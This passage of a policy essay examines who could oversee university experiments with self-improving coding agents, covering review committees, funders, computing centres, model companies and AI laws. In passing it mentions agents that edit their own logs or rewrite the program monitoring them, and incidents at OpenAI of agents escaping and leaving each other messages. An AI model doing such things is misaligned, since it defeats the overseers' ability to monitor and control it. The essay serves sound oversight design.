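A university committee that reviews a self-improving agent would have to judge both the research group's precautions and the harm that could follow if they failed or somebody misused the results. A person with the right training can test a precaution, for example by trying to edit the agent's logs from inside the sandbox. Nobody can test a forecast of misuse this way, and the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about where self-improvement would lead. A committee is therefore more likely to judge the precautions correctly than the potential harm. It would still need members who understand the precautions, would decide similar cases alike, and could annoy a colleague without repercussions.

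### Who on campus could assess an agent

Hardly anyone could assess a self-modifying agent alone, because the job combines several kinds of knowledge:

| Person | What they could judge | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-security officer | Isolation, credentials and network records | May not know how an agent exploits a badly designed test |
| Researcher who builds agents | How the improvement loop could go wrong | May be a friend or rival of the applicant, or the applicant |
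| Academic who studies software security | Whether the agent's skills would help an attacker | May have little time for routine cases |
| Lawyer, ethicist or community member | Who might suffer harm, and what the group would owe them | Depends on others to explain the experiment |

The Common Rule requires an IRB to be "sufficiently qualified" through its members' experience and expertise but sets no minimum, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A university that copied this wording for AI could appoint a committee of professors who had never run an agent.

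Existing committees know they have gaps in expertise. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world. Only a minority of those that dealt with scientific expertise found a general shortage of it, but problems came up more often with unfamiliar or complicated subjects, including data science. The team searched the literature in February 2022, before language-model agents were common, so the gap may be wider for agents.

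IRB staff say they teach themselves about AI. Vanessa McCaffery, an administrator at Cornell University's IRB, called herself "kind of the AI nerd on the IRB staff right now" in Report on Research Compliance (2024). Donella Comeau, vice chair of the IRB at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, complained that researchers often tell IRBs too little about their AI systems, partly to protect commercial secrets. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, the head of one Tanzanian health committee's office said that most training covered conventional ethics and clinical trials.

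*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a literature review, describes researchers who agreed that committees lacked AI expertise but thought their own projects raised the same issues as any other work with big data. That is a fair point about an algorithm that reads medical records, but experience with medical records won't help a committee notice that an agent can rewrite the program that monitors it.

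All these people were discussing research that involves humans or their data. Their comments suggest that a committee would have a lot to learn about agents, but don't suggest that it couldn't learn. Cornell's chief information security officer and a liaison to the university's lawyers already attend its IRB meetings. An AI committee could invite people in the same roles and ask the security officer to inspect the sandbox itself instead of a written description.

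### Outside members and a national panel

In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, the pathologist Brian Jackson suggests that IRBs recruit computer scientists for individual reviews. Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts helped when committees used them, but that little was known about how often this happened. For agent experiments, it would make sense to ask an expert at another university, who is less likely to work alongside the applicant.

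Members of the public who sit on these committees have more difficulty. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites studies in which unaffiliated and non-scientist members at academic health centres felt ill prepared and not respected. The 28 non-scientists on NIH's own IRBs were happier and felt listened to. According to Tumilty and colleagues, such members tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest.

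An experiment with no human participants has no consent form for a community member of the committee to review. That member would need another specific task, such as deciding whom the research group must warn if its agent reaches an outside system.

A shared national panel could bring together specialists most universities lack, and it would see enough projects to learn which precautions tend to fail. US medical research has already moved in this direction. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required a single IRB to review an HHS-supported study conducted at several institutions.

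However, distance makes it harder to check what happens after approval. GAO interviewed officials from 11 organisations that run IRBs. Of the five attached to research institutions, four routinely visited studies at their own institutions, but none of those four routinely visited studies they reviewed for others. A national panel for agent experiments would need someone on each campus to inspect the machine, because an applicant may not know that a student has left a password in a folder the agent can read.

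### What studies of IRBs have measured

Even expert committees may disagree with one another. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) collected 43 studies of how US IRBs work. Some examined differences in how IRBs handled payment, consent and the risks of collecting specimens, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a later paper from Thailand. Grady said that none of the studies had tried to measure how effective IRBs were, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*.

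The literature has since grown, but its focus has mostly stayed the same. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers, of which 74% assessed administrative processes. Only seven papers studied research participants, the people the committees are supposed to protect.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how one team sought approval for the same hospital-improvement study from 14 IRBs. Twelve used the faster expedited procedure, and two reviewed the study at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. The IRBs therefore differed over how much scrutiny an ordinary study needed, but a single study can't establish how much they would differ over a dangerous one.

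GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had still not assessed whether IRBs protect people. The agencies lacked validated measures, and an IRB's contribution is difficult to separate from that of careful researchers. The agencies inspect IRBs for compliance, but OHRP averaged seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering less than 1% of the IRBs it oversees. The serious violations that the other agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

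### The NeurIPS experiments

Better measurements of disagreement come from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

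| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without these, the committees disagreed on about 27%.

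Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement in 2014 to personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* into three parts:

y(i,j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i,j)

The variance was 1.28 for f, the quality that all reviewers see in the paper; 0.24 for b, the reviewer's general generosity; and 1.27 for e, the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After the organisers corrected for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Averaging more reviewers' scores would cancel some of that variation, but would not remove a blind spot they all shared.

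These results are only indirect evidence about risk review. A conference accepts roughly a quarter of its papers and judges them partly on novelty, which is a matter of taste. A risk committee has no quota and could approve every project or ask for changes. Many of the 2021 disagreements were also mild. When the organisers later asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way.

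Other disagreements look more like the ones a risk committee would have. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. A reviewer could miss an unprotected log file in the same way, which is a good reason to have two people examine a sandbox separately.

The committees also disagreed more, relative to chance, when they had to pick out a very small group. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with three papers on both lists. Dangerous agent experiments are presumably rare too, so a committee may have the most trouble with its most important task, picking them out. But a risk committee could use a clearer standard than "most exciting paper", such as whether the agent can reach the internet.

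In 2021, two sets of committees reviewed the same papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were not simply guessing. Still, each set caught little more than half of the 42 papers that at least one of them flagged.

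Ordinary reviewers, not an ethics committee, raised these flags, and they were unsure what to flag. The form covered everything from plagiarism to harmful applications. A trained committee with a narrower form might do better. But most proposals for overseeing agents begin with someone deciding whether a project needs a closer look, and that step went badly at NeurIPS.

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that both accept the papers with the most references. When they compared the actual review scores with citations seven years later, they found no correlation among accepted papers, though rejected papers with lower scores did tend to have fewer citations. If risk review works similarly, a committee might reliably stop a group with no sandbox but be poor at ranking the groups that have one.

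### Conflicts of interest

Capture, in which a reviewing body serves the people it reviews, can start with ordinary friendliness. Federal rules bar IRB members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but members don't always comply. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic IRB members about their ties to industry. Among those who reported conflicts, 20% had not always disclosed them, 32% had not always left the room, and 25% had voted anyway. Non-disclosure was 45% in an earlier survey, so the rules may have had some effect.

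The university has a financial interest of its own, because it receives part of many research grants as overheads. The Common Rule doesn't require IRBs to manage this kind of conflict of interest. Four of the IRBs that GAO interviewed bar anyone responsible for bringing in research money from serving on the board, and an AI committee could easily copy this rule.

A university could send projects to an outside company instead, as many medical researchers do. Independent IRBs reviewed 25% of US research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. By then, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of these independent reviews. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed might distract such IRBs from possible harm to participants. Others praised their well-trained staff.

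GAO has tested independent IRBs once, in an undercover investigation published in 2009. It submitted a made-up medical device to three of them, and one approved it. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA found its most serious class of violation in 7% of its inspections of independent IRBs, compared with 4% of IRB inspections overall. The difference is modest, and it reflects how well IRBs follow regulations rather than how well they protect people.

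For AI, the reviewers' own funding may matter more than fees. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported that, among AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The share may differ at other universities, and it is not evidence that the money changed anyone's judgement. But an expert funded by a model company might be too lenient with a project that uses the company's models, or too harsh on one that competes with the company.

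Excluding everyone with financial ties to AI companies could leave a committee with few people who understand agents, so disclosure is more practical. One IRB in GAO's sample checks its physicians against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay them. The United States has no similar register of what AI companies pay professors, so a committee would have to rely on what its members declare.

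### Protecting the university by saying no

A committee can also be too strict, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for a delay. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* warned in 2008 that unclear guidelines and fear of local liability could lead IRBs to impose inconsistent and unnecessary requirements. McCaffery told Report on Research Compliance that Cornell's IRB does not want to approve anything that might cause a legal problem for participants "or for the institution". The security officer and the lawyers' liaison may therefore contribute useful knowledge but also have a reason to refuse an experiment.

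Safety research could suffer most, because an application to study how agents sabotage their monitoring will sound alarming. A nervous committee might refuse it and approve one from a less careful group, which will sound much safer because the group has never considered sabotage.

Delay can begin before an application reaches the committee. In Patel and colleagues' study, IRBs took an average of 14 days to approve the project, but the researchers at each site had taken 45 days to submit it. The team suspected that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules were partly responsible. A six-week delay before submission would be a heavy burden for an experiment that runs for two weeks.

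### The federal panel on enhanced pathogens

The US government's experience with pathogens suggests that a well-qualified panel may have little to do. Under a 2017 framework, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services weighed the risks and benefits of proposed experiments that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It reviewed only the experiments that funding agencies chose to send.

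Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. It never saw the NIH-funded work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which he thinks it should have reviewed. He wrote for *Reason*, a magazine that favours limited government, and relied heavily on critics of such research.

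The caseload may also have been small because very few experiments met the definition. The number of reviews doesn't show whether this is the reason, because nobody independent checked the projects that the agencies held back from review.

A similar dispute followed in July 2025, when NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under a new order. Critics complained that the list included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and long-standing opponent of dangerous pathogen research, accused NIH's virology staff of leaving out their own projects.

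A national panel on agents would have the same weakness if research groups or their funders chose its cases. It could reduce the problem by auditing a random sample of projects that nobody referred, much as the 2026 life-sciences policy allows. Regular audits would also give the panel practice, which a few cases in several years do not.

### Remedies

Narrow checklists are the most direct way to reduce disagreement. Reviewers can disagree about whether a project is dangerous, whereas an inspector can test whether the agent can write to the folder that holds its logs. But a checklist covers only the problems its writers thought of. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on old wikis, a problem few checklists from 2025 would have mentioned. A university would have to update its list after each published incident and let inspectors raise problems that aren't on it.

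Audits could show whether a committee notices problems if they test its decisions. Accreditation, the usual mark of quality for IRBs, focuses on policies and paperwork and does not include auditing IRB meetings or decisions. GAO suggests mock applications as one alternative. For agent experiments, a security specialist could write several, some with a hidden fault such as an editable log and others with alarming subjects but sound precautions. The university would learn how often its committee missed a real fault and how often it refused a safe project. The results would cover only the faults the specialist thought to include, but nobody has even that much information about IRBs in general.

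If universities published their committees' decisions, research groups could see how committees had treated similar projects, and outsiders could spot a university that approved everything. Publication may not make committees agree. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, yet its committees were about as inconsistent in 2021 as in 2014. Universities would also have to remove details that could help someone attack a system, or delay publication until the run was over.

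An appeal helps a group whose project a committee has wrongly refused, but it doesn't correct a wrongful approval, because the applicant has no reason to complain. Appeals also need judges who didn't make the original decision. When two NeurIPS committees disagreed about a paper and senior reviewers were shown the other committee's reasoning, only 7% of their answers conceded that the other committee had been right. The survey covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, but its result is a good reason not to copy China's rule that the original committee hears the appeal.

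With a pooled panel, a project at several universities would need only one review. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review by several local IRBs was likely to burden research at multiple centres. A single panel would also treat universities more consistently, but any mistake in its standards would affect all of them. It could look for such mistakes by sending one application in ten to a second group of reviewers, as NeurIPS did with papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that this added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work.

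## Which projects each form of oversight would reach

A committee can review only the projects it receives. Many self-improving agent experiments are so small that nobody outside the laboratory would hear of them before publication. A hypothetical but ordinary project shows who might notice such an experiment, and when.

### One student's agent

A doctoral student at a US university builds a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. She spends about $22,000 of university money that her professor controls, roughly the price of one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench. The agent calls a commercial model over the internet, and a small model on the laboratory's own graphics processors screens the proposed edits. The run takes two weeks.

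Her professor knows about the experiment, and her thesis committee may have read a proposal, mainly to judge whether it would make a good thesis. Nobody else has to approve it. The project involves no human subjects or recombinant DNA, so neither the IRB nor the biosafety committee reviews it. She didn't apply for a grant, so no funder's reviewers read about it either.

The purchasing office may see a $22,000 order for model credits and check how the seller stores university data, but that check doesn't cover the agent. The information-security office could see traffic between the laboratory and the model company, but half the campus may be using the same service, so the office would probably look into it only if the agent started probing other machines or a stranger complained.

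The company that provides the model sees more of the experiment than any other overseer and could close the account, but it can't see the sandbox, and its usage policies don't mention self-improvement. The student fills in a conference checklist only after the agent has finished.

### Changing one fact at a time

Even if an NSF grant pays for the experiment, NSF may first learn of it from a paragraph in the annual report, unless the professor had already planned it when applying. Under a fellowship, NSF might pay the student's stipend while the university buys the model credits, and a condition on "software in the project" might then not apply. Federal fellowships, traineeships and training grants in science and engineering totalled $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2024, down 13.9% from the previous year, according to NCSES, NSF's statistics centre.

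A student who uses NAIRR time has to describe the project in a computing request, and the centre's staff can log the project's traffic and end the job. If the agent still calls a commercial model, the company sees the code its model writes, while the centre sees what that code does. Unless they compare logs, neither might link a suspicious edit to the unusual network connection it causes.

When a laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company is involved, so there is no purchase order, contract or company filter. If the machine is also offline, the security office has no network traffic to monitor. Nobody outside the group can then follow the run, although an offline agent is also the least likely to harm outsiders.

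When a project has a company co-author, oversight depends on whose machines run the agent. If the student runs it in her university laboratory, the company's involvement may add only a research agreement, which university lawyers review for ownership and publication rights. If the co-author runs it at work, the company's internal rules apply instead of any campus rule about university machines, even if the student designed the whole experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine had both university and company authors.

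A partner abroad may bring in another reviewer. A Chinese university might have to review the project under the 2023 measures, and a European group with Horizon Europe money would fill in the ethics table. The closest existing duty in the United States is financial disclosure. Universities must disclose gifts and contracts from a foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year, as Hunton's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* explains. A foreign partner's payment of half the cost of a $22,000 experiment would fall far below that threshold unless the same source gave the university much more, and the disclosure would not describe the agent.

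Finally, the student might pay for everything herself and work from home. The model company would still see her requests but might not know they were for a thesis. Few students can spend $22,000, but some versions cost far less. The Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run used 768 processor-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

In the table, "now" means that a body can already see or stop the run, although none is known to check for self-modification. "New rule" means that the body could oversee the run only after adopting a new rule. IRBs and biosafety committees have no column because they would see none of these projects.

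| Project | University committee or safety rule | Funder or foreign ethics body | Computing centre | Model company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University money, commercial model, own processors | New rule | No | No | Now |
| NSF money | New rule | Now, but a clause on agents would be new | No | Now |
| NAIRR time | New rule | NSF, through a new rule for NAIRR users | Now, but a check for self-modification would be new | Now |
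| Open-weight model, own processors | New rule | No | No | No |
| Company co-author runs the agent at work | New rule, if it covers students' research anywhere | No | No | Now, unless the company uses its own model |
| Partner abroad | New rule for the work on campus | Possibly now, depending on the country and funder | No | Now |
| Personal account at home | New rule, if it covers students' research anywhere | No | No | Now |

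A university rule could cover the projects in every row of the table, but in the co-author and personal-account rows it would depend on the student reporting her own project. Grant terms would cover far fewer rows, though some of those may account for most of the field's funding.

### Who pays for university computer science

US universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, and the federal government paid for 55% of it, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). Computer and information science depends on federal money more than most fields do. The split by agency comes from NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*:

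| Source of money for computer and information science, 2024 | Millions of dollars | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Defense | 1,151 | 29% |
| NSF | 910 | 23% |
| Other federal agencies | 536 | 14% |
| Universities' own funds | 857 | 22% |
| Business | 188 | 5% |
| Non-profits | 110 | 3% |
| State and local government | 96 | 2% |
| Other | 108 | 3% |

An NSF clause on agents would therefore apply to less than a quarter of the spending. If the Defense Department also adopted it, the clause would apply to just over half, and a government-wide clause would apply to about two-thirds. In electrical and computer-related engineering, where some of this work also happens, NSF pays for 13% and the Defense Department for 44%.

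Even the University of Texas at Austin, which ranks first in NSF-funded research, gets most of its research money elsewhere. In fiscal year 2025 it spent $182 million from NSF, about 13% of its research total, and $393 million from the Defense Department, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). NSF's share of new projects may also be shrinking. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported that NSF had made significantly fewer awards than usual with nine days left in the fiscal year.

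These shares measure dollars, but a cheap experiment can matter as much as an expensive one. NSF also counts only research that universities account for separately, so the student's $22,000 might not appear if it came from a general departmental budget. Universities' own $857 million would pay for about 39,000 runs at what hers cost. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because research totals include overheads that sponsors did not cover. AAU, an association of research universities, puts those overheads at more than $7 billion across all fields.

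The gap would also vary by campus. The federal government is the main funder at Johns Hopkins, as Gowder points out, but the largest source is institutional funds at California State University, Fullerton, and business funds at the Milwaukee School of Engineering. A grant condition might cover most agent projects at one of these schools and hardly any at another.

### Rules for one grant and rules for the whole university

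The sample NSF condition applies only to work funded by the grant, so it would not cover the student's original project, even if a professor at the same university had to comply with it. The Common Rule similarly covers federally supported studies, unless a university chooses to extend it to others.

The NIH Guidelines, by contrast, cover all recombinant DNA research at a university if NIH funds any of it. If NSF adopted a similar rule, a grant for one self-improving agent would subject every such agent at the university to the rule, including the student's and the one on the offline machine.

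Hunton reports that the Department of Education treats compliance with the foreign-funding rule as a condition of taking part in federal student aid, so the rule can bind a college that has no research grants. Tying agent safety to student aid in the same way would reach nearly every US university. But one badly configured sandbox could then threaten thousands of students' grants and loans, a penalty far out of proportion to the risk.

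A rule triggered by federal AI research money seems more reasonable. It would cover the universities where most of this work probably happens, and it would stop a group from avoiding safeguards by charging a run to a different account. But it would also bind researchers who never took federal money, at a time when many of them distrust federal conditions. The rule would be easier to defend if it required only isolation, logging and registration, and left approval to the university.

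### Academic exemptions in AI laws

New York and the EU both exempt much academic research from their AI laws, so these laws would not fill all the gaps. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols. The governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

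The final version of New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's similar law has neither limit. The New York exemption also covers the Empire AI Consortium, which runs shared computing for the state's universities, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

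Removing the exemption would not bring a university student's scaffold experiment under California's law, which covers only models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If all eight processors in the Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run had worked at full speed, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would have performed roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations in 96 hours. The threshold is about 36,000 times higher, and that run didn't train a model.

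The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research based on its purpose and stage, regardless of who does it, so both companies and universities can rely on the exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

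The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Running an agent that emails strangers might count as such a test, but running one that edits Python files in a container would not. A project that loses the exemption has only the duties the Act sets for its type of system. A general coding agent probably isn't "high-risk", so few duties might apply to the student.

### Moving the work elsewhere

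Critics of review argue that it would drive these experiments into companies or abroad, where universities would know even less about them. No known study has measured this for AI. The closest evidence, from biology and medicine, is mixed.

In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to make insulin using a human gene. NIH's guidelines required the strictest containment, so the team took the experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, where contamination spoiled it. A rival team from the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre succeeded first by building its genes chemically, which the guidelines restricted far less. The guidelines therefore led one experiment to move abroad and helped a company succeed first, but the Harvard team went to Britain to comply with them rather than to avoid them.

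Local regulation does not always drive an industry away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed one of the first city ordinances on recombinant DNA in 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Companies had other reasons to be there, above all Harvard and MIT, but the ordinance didn't keep them out.

Funding limits can also move work to other funders. After President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, some US laboratories turned to private donors, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state funding. This case is better evidence of what happens when a funder refuses money than of what happens when it reviews a project's safeguards.

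The FDA requires ethics review of new drug trials whoever pays for them, so a company can't avoid review by declining a federal grant. Companies can choose their reviewer, though, and have increasingly turned to independent institutional review boards. Universities could similarly turn to outside panels to review agent experiments if they were allowed to choose among them.

Agents are much easier to move than viruses or patients. The student's co-author could run the same code that evening from a company account. How often this happened would probably depend on how long the review took. Few people would move an experiment out of a university to avoid a registration form, but a 30-day review of a two-week experiment would give a group with a company partner a good reason to let the partner run it. The move could make the run safer if the company had a full-time security team, although the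 incidents at OpenAI show that security staff don't always notice an escape. It could also make the run more dangerous if the company had a stronger model.

Supporters of partial coverage can reply that rules often influence people they don't bind. Many biotechnology companies followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, and leading medical journals expect ethics approval for studies on people, regardless of who paid for them. In software, rules can spread even more directly because groups copy each other's code. Liu and colleagues took their container set-up from earlier archive experiments, so a sandbox that one funded laboratory builds to satisfy NSF could become the default for groups without grants.

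However, a group can copy a sandbox without the university knowing about the experiment, and without giving anyone outside the group the power to stop it. People who think safeguards are a waste of time can also delete them. Conferences could reach some of these groups by requiring authors to state how they contained an agent and who checked. This requirement would also apply to the student working at home if she wanted to publish.
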